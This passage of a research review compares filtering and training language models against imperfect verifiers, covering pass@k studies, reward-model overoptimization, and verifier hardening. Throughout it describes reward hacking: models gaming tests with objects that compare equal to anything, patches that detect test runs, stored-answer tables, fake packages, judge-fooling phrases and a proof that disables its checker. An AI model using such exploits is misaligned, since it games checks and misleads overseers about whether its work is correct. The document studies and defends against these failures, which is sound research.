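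The proof assumes that the original model produces varied solutions and has a reasonable chance of beating its own average. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in common models. In their experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of verifier-based methods over imitating an expert grew with the token budget. However, they count search with a verifier as a verifier-based method, so their result doesn't favor training over filtering.

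*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares two ways to train a generator on human preferences. Developers can fit the generator directly to the preference data, or first fit a reward model to the data and then train the generator on its scores. The reward model adds no information, and the paper proves that both methods give the same result under ideal conditions. In its summarization tests, however, the reward-model method worked better, raising a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate against human-written summaries from 49.7% to 56.1% with the same data and number of updates. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple judge is easier to learn from limited data, and training then only has to consider generators that are optimal for some simple judge.

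### Does training add anything to the original model?

If training builds the effect of filtering into the model, the original model should match the trained one when given more attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. With a perfect verifier and training that reaches its ideal optimum, the trained model should lead at every *k*, with the original catching up as *k* grows but never overtaking it.

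Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR outperformed the original models at small *k* but fell behind them at large *k*, across math, programming and visual reasoning. On one math benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses did not explain this. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. That supports the amortization view, but the original models' lead at large *k* also means that training lost some solutions that a filter would have kept.

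Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models for these crossovers at the usual limits on response length. Only one crossover passed a statistical test, and narrowly; none passed after a correction for multiple tests. The length limit alone could create or hide a crossover, because the original models hit it more often. On 1,060 new competition problems with a much higher limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their originals somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

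Yang traced the losses to about 3% of the problems, on which the trained model kept returning the same wrong answer. The original model solved each of two AIME competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. One trained model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Results on hard problems still improved on average. Training therefore works like a filter on most problems but fails badly on a few.

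*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@k can hide new abilities. If one of 8 training attempts succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can hardly raise pass@256 but can reduce variety. In the paper's experiment, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable. When the model was trained only on problems with no successes among the 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

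*KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information over many steps, also provides evidence of new abilities. The trained model scored higher with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. But failing sixteen times is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all sixteen attempts, and one that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing 256 in a row. Amortization alone could make such rare successes common.

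Other researchers have tried to reproduce the gains without RLVR's reward. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Karan and Du matched RLVR in 2025 by resampling from the original model. The paper also finds that on arithmetic RLVR changes a model's outputs more than its internal representations of errors. But in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) got only limited gains on math by training models to favor outputs that were already likely. Adding a reward for correct answers produced larger, more stable gains. This fits the view that training does what filtering does, since a filter also relies on the verifier to tell which of a model's likely answers are right.

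*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines where the gain from reinforcement learning arises within individual responses. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling, which favors outputs to which the original model already assigns high probability, did not consistently recover this gain. Replacing a small number of the original model's token choices with the trained model's did recover it, and the combination solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did.

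## The case that the checker must withstand attack, not merely be accurate

The arguments for filtering and for training both assume that the verifier makes mistakes, and they differ over which use of it does less harm. On the third view, the harm depends on which mistakes the verifier makes. If it rejects every wrong output that training could reach, every rewarded output is correct and training has no errors to exploit. If it accepts even one, training may find it, and so may a filter that draws enough samples.

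### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

Developers usually measure a verifier by its error rate on the generator's current outputs, which they can estimate by independently grading a sample. Adversarial robustness depends on whether the verifier accepts any wrong output, however rare now, that training could make common.

A verifier can have an excellent error rate and no robustness at all. Suppose it judges every output correctly except for one exploit, the object from the running example that compares equal to anything. The generator solves 20% of tasks and writes the exploit in 0.01% of attempts, so the verifier is right 99.99% of the time. Compare that generator with two others that training might produce:

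| Generator | Correct outputs | Average reward | Verifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0.20 | 99.99% |
| Solves 90% of tasks, no exploits | 90% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Writes only the exploit | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

The verifier is the same in every row, yet it gives more reward to the generator that is always wrong than to the one that is right nine times out of ten. A KL penalty as weak as DeepSeek's would not change that.

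The table shows what the reward permits, but training reaches that outcome only if the generator writes the exploit at least occasionally. Training draws far more samples than a test does. If one output in a million is an exploit, a test on 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of finding none, while a run of 5.3 million outputs, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would produce about five. GRPO also heavily reinforces an exploit that is the only output in its group to pass, giving it an advantage of +3.87 in a group of 16, compared with +1.73 when 4 of the 16 pass.

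### Random errors and persistent errors

The pattern of a verifier's errors can matter more than their rate. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong outputs, at random, and redraws its errors at every attempt. A wrong output then earns 0.5 on average and a correct one earns 1, so training still favors correct outputs. If the verifier accepts wrong outputs with probability *f* and rejects correct ones with probability *m*, a correct output's average lead is

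(1 − *m*) − *f*

In the theory that Gupta and Joshi review, the generator learns as long as this number is positive, though more slowly as it shrinks, and gets worse if it is negative. But when an error is persistent, the verifier repeats it whenever the same kind of output appears. That output earns a reward of 1 on every attempt, so the error does not average out.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3 8B, an open model, on short programming problems. With probability *p*, they reversed every test result for a whole group of outputs, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. This reverses the sign of each output's advantage *A*, so the average advantage is

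(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

At *p* = 0.2, the average signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its strength. The model's test score was 89.0% with accurate tests. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at error rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The margins of error are wider than these differences, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold.

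They also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the result does not cover persistent errors. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 70.4%, then declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1%. They trained the model only once with each judge.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and persistent errors directly. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using verifiers with errors that they had planted. The models then had the following accuracy on new problems:

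| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

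Persistent rejections did little harm in this case because the models learned to avoid the rejected format, but persistent acceptances did much more harm. When "Certainly" triggered acceptance, the models opened with that word and kept reasoning mostly correctly, but they had little left to learn from once nearly every output passed. When "python" triggered it, they wrote Python-like code and made up its result.

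Further runs with 51 short phrases as triggers help explain the difference. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse, while phrases that tended to accompany correct answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases that went with wrong answers disappeared because the generator got more reward without them.

A verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to the quality of the models trained with it. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

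Whether a verifier withstands attack also depends on the generator, which has to find an exploit that works reliably. When "python" earned an undeserved pass only half the time, the models did not learn to use it. A third model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's error had no effect on it.

### Judges that accept almost nothing as an answer

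Language-model judges make persistent errors even when nobody has planted them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao and colleagues gave judges answers that consisted of a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When a generator was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

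The survey describes a similar failure in *AdvJudge-Zero*, by Li, Wu and Liu. In 5 of 10 training runs on math problems, the generator collapsed, mostly into returning empty outputs, which the judge accepted. This behavior emerged within about 170 steps.

A verifier that is more accurate on ordinary answers may not produce a better model when used for training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several verifiers for math, using GPT-4o as an independent grader. With a verifier fine-tuned for the job, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 iterations. The two stayed close with a rule-based checker and with an untuned model. Egashira and colleagues summarize the study as finding that model-based verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to hack, so training with them produced worse models.

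GPT-4o can make mistakes too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks for which a program can score every output exactly. In every replication, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a verifier that was too lenient had a lower true reward than one trained on exact rewards, and the difference was statistically significant in most replications.

### How many coding tasks accept a wrong solution

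An early version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) estimated that 25% to 28.5% of audited coding tasks accept a wrong solution. A revised version lowers the figures and shows how strongly they depend on the attacker.

Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. For each one, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and part of the reference fix, and had it write up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the patches and compared the behavior of the passing ones with that of the reference fix. One passing patch detected when either of two test functions was running and skipped the fix only then.

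With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the checker accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix for 22.4% of the tasks. The earlier figure was higher because it included three tasks on which the attacker had produced the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%, or 32.0% if the attacker could not see the reference fix. In R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built for training, the checker accepted a wrong patch for 2 to 4 of the 16 tasks.

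A patch can differ from the reference and still be valid. If we count only differences on cases the bug report describes, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

The audit's results on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, show the difference between accuracy and robustness. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. But among 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted in ordinary use, language-model reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The tests are fairly accurate on what models normally submit, but a model trying to cheat could still exploit them on many more tasks.

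Wrong patches also get into training data. Developers had trained a coding model on a set of solutions chosen because they passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these solutions, and the main review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One solution detected the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

If robustness decides the matter, developers should attack the verifier before a generator does. Software engineers look for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs, a method called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers in five steps:

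1. Choose some tasks with known answers.
2. Generate outputs that use particular tricks, such as giving two contradictory answers or printing the expected result instead of returning it.
3. Run each output through the verifier and through a stricter reference verifier.
4. Record both verdicts.
5. Examine the outputs that the verifier accepts and the reference rejects.

Ray tried this on verifiers with planted bugs. The verifiers accepted 83% of wrong math answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of wrong programs. Ray then added checks one at a time to see which repairs mattered. The math verifier had accepted the correct number anywhere in the response. Requiring a marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly eliminated the rest. For code, no longer counting printed text as a result cut false acceptances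 from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut them to zero.

The bugs were easy to find from the reward alone. Random search over a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within four queries in all 100 math trials and all 100 tool-call trials. When a simple optimizer kept and varied the best-scoring math answers, the average reward from the buggy verifier reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers passed the strict verifier.

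A false-acceptance rate of zero covers only the tricks that someone thought to include in the test. A stricter checker can also be unable to read as many outputs. In a test of existing math checkers, one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and could read 90% of the outputs, while a stricter one accepted none of the wrong answers but could read only 76% of the outputs.

### Loops of attack and repair

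Fuzzing relies on a list of tricks. A language model can look for new ones, and Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, built a procedure around this with three model roles:

1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If all fail, the loop ends.
2. A fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the verifier to block it.
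3. A solver attempts the task properly. If its solution fails, the loop discards the change.

The loop then attacks the repaired verifier, which matters because many tasks have several weaknesses. In one task that required a virtual display, models passed by installing fake software packages, running a fake process, or replacing the program that reported the screen resolution.

Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the verifier's code, which gave a weak model a better chance of finding exploits that a stronger model might find without the code. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, repairs by Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0%. All the KernelBench tasks they hardened share one verifier, so a repair found on one task could protect the rest. On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks,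 the rate fell only from 39% to 17%.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, added a step before the loop. They moved the verifier to a separate environment that receives only the files the task is supposed to produce. A small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, had these success rates:

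| State of the verifier | Solving the task properly | Attacking without seeing the verifier | Attacking after reading its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs rejected few legitimate solutions, but they left many exploits for an attacker that knew where to look. A generator in training usually can't read the verifier's code, though it gets feedback on far more attempts than Opus 5 had in these tests. The 12.1% may therefore understate what the generator could find.

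### Training a judge on the outputs that fooled it

Developers can patch unit tests line by line, but they can't fix a judge that way because its weaknesses are in its weights. They can instead collect outputs that fooled the judge, label them as wrong and train it further. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject truncated answers, which cut its acceptance of near-empty answers to 0.1%. That test did not involve training a generator against the new judge.

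Li, Wu and Liu ran that test. Their hardened judges prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. Yet a new search found short strings that made the hardened judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. Training the judges had removed the weaknesses that the generator was finding, but not others that a more determined attacker could find.

### MaxProof

The Chinese company MiniMax redesigned a verifier after a generator exploited an earlier one. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system, which writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A companion article by MiniMax, also titled *MaxProof*, details the earlier failure.

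In that run, a single judge graded proofs against a scoring guide. The reward rose, but the share of proofs that scored well in training and badly with an independent grader also rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Solutions grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. The generator also copied the format of model solutions and glossed over difficult steps with phrases such as "it can be shown". MiniMax concluded that a verifier used as a reward should prioritize avoiding false acceptances over average accuracy, even if it rejects more correct proofs.

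The new verifier has four layers:

1. Simple rules give zero to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long ones.
2. A model rewrites the remaining proofs in a standard format, so that style has less effect on the score.
3. Three differently configured verifiers grade each proof. They draw on two models, and work with or without a scoring guide.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

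If each verifier independently accepted a given wrong proof 10% of the time, all three would accept it only 0.1% of the time. If their errors always coincided, the rate would stay at 10%. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The lowest-score rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each verifier independently accepts 90% of them, all three accept only 73%.

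The trained model, combined with an extensive search over candidate proofs, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, above the gold-medal threshold on both. The scores show that training on a fallible verifier can work on hard problems, but they don't isolate the effect of the new verifier, because MiniMax also trained the model to find and repair errors.

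### A moving target

Hardening tests a verifier against current attackers, but future generators will be stronger. In Rajan's audit, a newer attacker raised the share of exploitable tasks from 22.4% to 57.8% on unchanged tests. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Terminal-Bench 4.1 held up better, with Sonnet 5.5 finding exploits on only 2 of 62 tasks. One of those exploits was a Lean proof that disabled part of the proof checker.

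Automatic repair has its own problems. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests rejected the reference fix. A judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were now secure, but running the tests confirmed only one. Repairs worked much better once Rajan required each new test to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong one. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

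Defenders of the third view reply that filters face stronger generators too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. No one had trained the strong generator on that verifier's verdicts; its mistakes were more convincing. When MaxProof's search uses the verifier as a filter, it guards against the same problem by stopping early only if at least two candidate proofs get perfect marks, because a single perfect mark may be an error.

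The reply shows that filters need robust verifiers, but not that those verifiers must be as robust as the ones used for training. A generator that improves for other reasons may happen to produce bad outputs that pass a filter more often. Training on the verifier's verdicts also rewards any bad outputs that verifier accepts. The bound on best-of-n still holds for a stronger generator, but training has no such bound.

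## Does the true score fall sooner under selection or under training?

Erik Jenner suspected that filtering looks safer only because nobody optimizes as hard with filtering as with training. Researchers can check this by applying both methods to the same flawed verifier and recording the proxy score, which the method optimizes, and the gold score, which stands for what the developers want. Typically both scores rise at first, and then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score starts to fall after a smaller change in the distribution of outputs under selection than under training, but the two methods look much alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score.

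### The founding experiment

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the first careful comparison of selection and training, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead.

1. This gold model compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, which gave 100,000 comparisons.
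2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. These were the proxies.
3. They optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.
4. They scored the resulting outputs with the gold model, on a scale where the original generator averages 0.

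One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge". Gold scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and their rise and fall is clear only in averages over many prompts.

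### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence. For best-of-n they could calculate the divergence instead of measuring it. As the discussion of BOND showed, best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by *n* × *F*^(*n*−1), where *F* is the fraction of the generator's outputs that score no higher. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns. For those outputs, ln *F* averages −1/*n*, so

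KL = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

| Draws (*n*) | KL (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the *n* draws, as with long texts. But if a generator has only two outputs, each with probability 1/2, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula also overestimates the divergence for pass/fail verifiers. In the running example, the true divergence levels off at 1.5 nats.

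### The two curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

Reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* are positive and differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks where the curve's slope is zero. The slope is *a* − 2*bd* for best-of-n and *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b* for reinforcement learning.

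| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak is at *d* = | *a*/(2*b*) | e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | *a*²/(4*b*) | *b* e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Gold score is back to 0 at *d* = | *a*/*b* | e^(*a*/*b*) |

Best-of-n therefore loses its whole gain in true score at twice the distance where that score peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at e times its own peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

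Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicts them. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to *d* = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

A better proxy delays the decline. As the proxies got larger, *b* shrank smoothly for both methods, and a single value of *a* fitted all the reinforcement learning runs. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Generator size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's.

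### Why KL divergence can't compare the two methods

For a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning at first gains less gold score than best-of-n, and its gold score peaks at a higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues explain that training uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same result, so they reject the conclusion that the later peak makes training safer.

Best-of-*n* stays close to the original generator, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each training step builds on the changes made by earlier steps, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence may be unrelated to either score. For example, if training makes the generator start every answer with a phrase that it originally used 1% of the time, that alone adds 4.6 nats of divergence, more than the total for best-of-100, even if neither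 score changes.

The proxy score is a fairer scale because both methods optimize it. On that scale, the two curves have similar shapes. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, then peaks at a slightly higher gold score than best-of-n. At a matched proxy score, filtering did not preserve the gold score better than training in this experiment, which favors the view that the two methods do the same thing.

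Adding a KL penalty to training did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty stopped the score from changing after a certain point, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A comparison at matched proxy scores covers only the range that a filter can reach, and training can go much further. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to write programs that draw pictures. It estimates that an early version of the model would need between a million and 100 million samples per task to match later versions from the same run of about 1,000 steps. The estimate is rough because it extends fitted lines well beyond the data. Still, it suggests that Jenner was right about the cause and that filtering has a practical advantage anyway, because few developers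 would pay for enough samples to push a filter as far past the peak in true score as an ordinary training run can go.

### Why the gold score falls

The decline is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimize it. *Embedded Agency* describes four mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, and two of them are enough to explain the curves.

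A regressional Goodhart effect occurs because the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball team that chooses players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones. In the simplest model, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. By the same rule as in Sam Marks's toy model, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

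Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on a system that repeatedly wrote four versions of an instruction and compared their scores on a small set of tasks. Across nine settings, the fraction of the best version's apparent gain that held up on other tasks was about what the noise model implied.

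In this model the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so something else must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart effects, which occur when optimization leads to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. On this interpretation, *b* mostly measures extremal effects, while regressional effects make *a* smaller than the initial slope of the proxy score.

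The size of the largest errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, a higher proxy score can go with a lower gold score among the top proxy scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for training with a KL penalty. If large errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, but if they are too common, some generators earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original. The sentence that LawrenceC's verifier mistakenly scored at 100,000 is an extreme error of this kind. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in real reward models and found a pattern consistent with the harmless case, though they warn that future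 sources of reward may differ.

Gao and colleagues' curves leave out adversarial Goodhart effects, in which the generator actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and advised caution in extending the curves to more capable models.

### Where best-of-n turns down

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under common conditions, the average gold score has at most one turning point as the number of draws, *n*, grows. The score can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

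A small example shows how the rise and fall comes about. Suppose an output's gold score equals its proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of outputs are exploits with a gold score of 0. The average gold score under best-of-n is then

*n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95^(*n*+1)

Under selection, the true score is 0.45 with one draw and peaks at 0.62 with four. It falls to 0.39 with 16 draws and to 0.04 with 64, because at least one exploit is nearly always among the 64.

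The theorem also covers the ideal result of training as its KL penalty weakens, so the true score can rise and then fall under training too. Khalaf and colleagues devised Best-of-Poisson, a form of selection that draws a random number of outputs. When Best-of-Poisson and ideal training have the same average proxy score, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher.

If there is only one peak, developers can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their algorithm calculates the best *n* from a sample of outputs with both proxy and gold scores. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks randomly among the draws but favors higher-scoring ones. In one test, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about 50 draws upward, tuned soft best-of-n had a gold score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues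 (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise found that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor. But this tuning requires some gold scores, which developers may not have.

### When best-of-n is optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how much gold score a filter can lose to a verifier's errors. Part of their result follows from the earlier proof that best-of-n makes no output more than *n* times likelier. Let *w* be the factor by which it changes an output's probability, Δ the verifier's error on that output, and ε the root-mean-square error on the original generator's outputs. Averaged over those outputs, *w* is 1, and it never exceeds *n*, so the average of *w*² is at most *n*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the outputs that the filter returns is

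E[*w*|Δ|] ≤ √E[*w*²] × √E[Δ²] ≤ ε√*n*

The filter can also fail because none of its draws is good. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the total loss, relative to a better generator, by

*C*/*n* + ε√*n*

where *C* is smaller if the original generator already produces good outputs fairly often. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.20 at 100 draws, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.00 at 10,000. If gold scores run from 0 to 1, the last figure guarantees nothing.

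The growth with √*n* can actually happen. Suppose the generator produces a bad output once in *n* draws, and the verifier overrates it by ε√*n*, enough to give it the top score. The verifier's root-mean-square error is still ε, but best-of-*n* returns the bad output about 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n is close to optimal if *n* is well chosen and matching a better generator's performance doesn't require making any output far more likely. It suits tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, because the ideal filter makes every right answer more likely by the same factor. In other cases, best-of-n can fall short of what is possible even with the best *n*.

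Huang and colleagues therefore designed a more cautious filter, in which the chance of keeping an output rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Its guarantee does not weaken as the number of draws grows. They tested it on grade-school math with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using up to 8,192 draws. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unfiltered model, while the cautious filter raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious filter by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes another cautious filter, designed to take advantage of verifiers whose errors are milder than the worst case Huang and colleagues assume.

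This theory doesn't favor selection over training. The cautious filter imitates training with a chi-squared divergence penalty, which discourages large increases in probability much more strongly than a KL penalty does. Earlier work proved the same guarantee for training with the chi-squared penalty, and showed that training with a KL penalty can fail to achieve it, however the penalty is set.

### How much optimization the data can support

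Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the proxy learns from *M* comparisons between responses, and *K* is the KL budget. The gain in gold score is at most

σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *p* is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The proof combines two limits. A budget of *K* nats can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most σ√(2*K*). And *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* responses, so the gain can't exceed what choosing the best of the relevant ones would bring.

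Once *K* reaches about ln(*pM*), further optimization brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. If every response is relevant (*p* = 1), this limit is about 6.4 nats with 600 comparisons and 12.6 nats with 300,000. Using 500 times as much data therefore roughly doubles the limit and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores under best-of-n, a curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. The two curves were too close to tell apart for that proxy, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger ones.

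In these tests, Aouad and colleagues used two methods, neither of which trained a generator. One was best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. The other reweighted the same pool of responses by e^(score/β), which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They leave tests with real training to future work. Their law therefore predicts how high the gold score can go, but it doesn't show that training reaches that score or how fast the score falls if training continues.

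### The same inflation without training

Scores can also become badly inflated without any weight updates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, first produced the effect by training. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each grade-school math question and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model to make accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The scores did not inflate in this way when the reward was an exact match with the answer key instead of the judge's verdict.

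Accuracy was low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so low accuracy left room for a large gap. When the model could reason first, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

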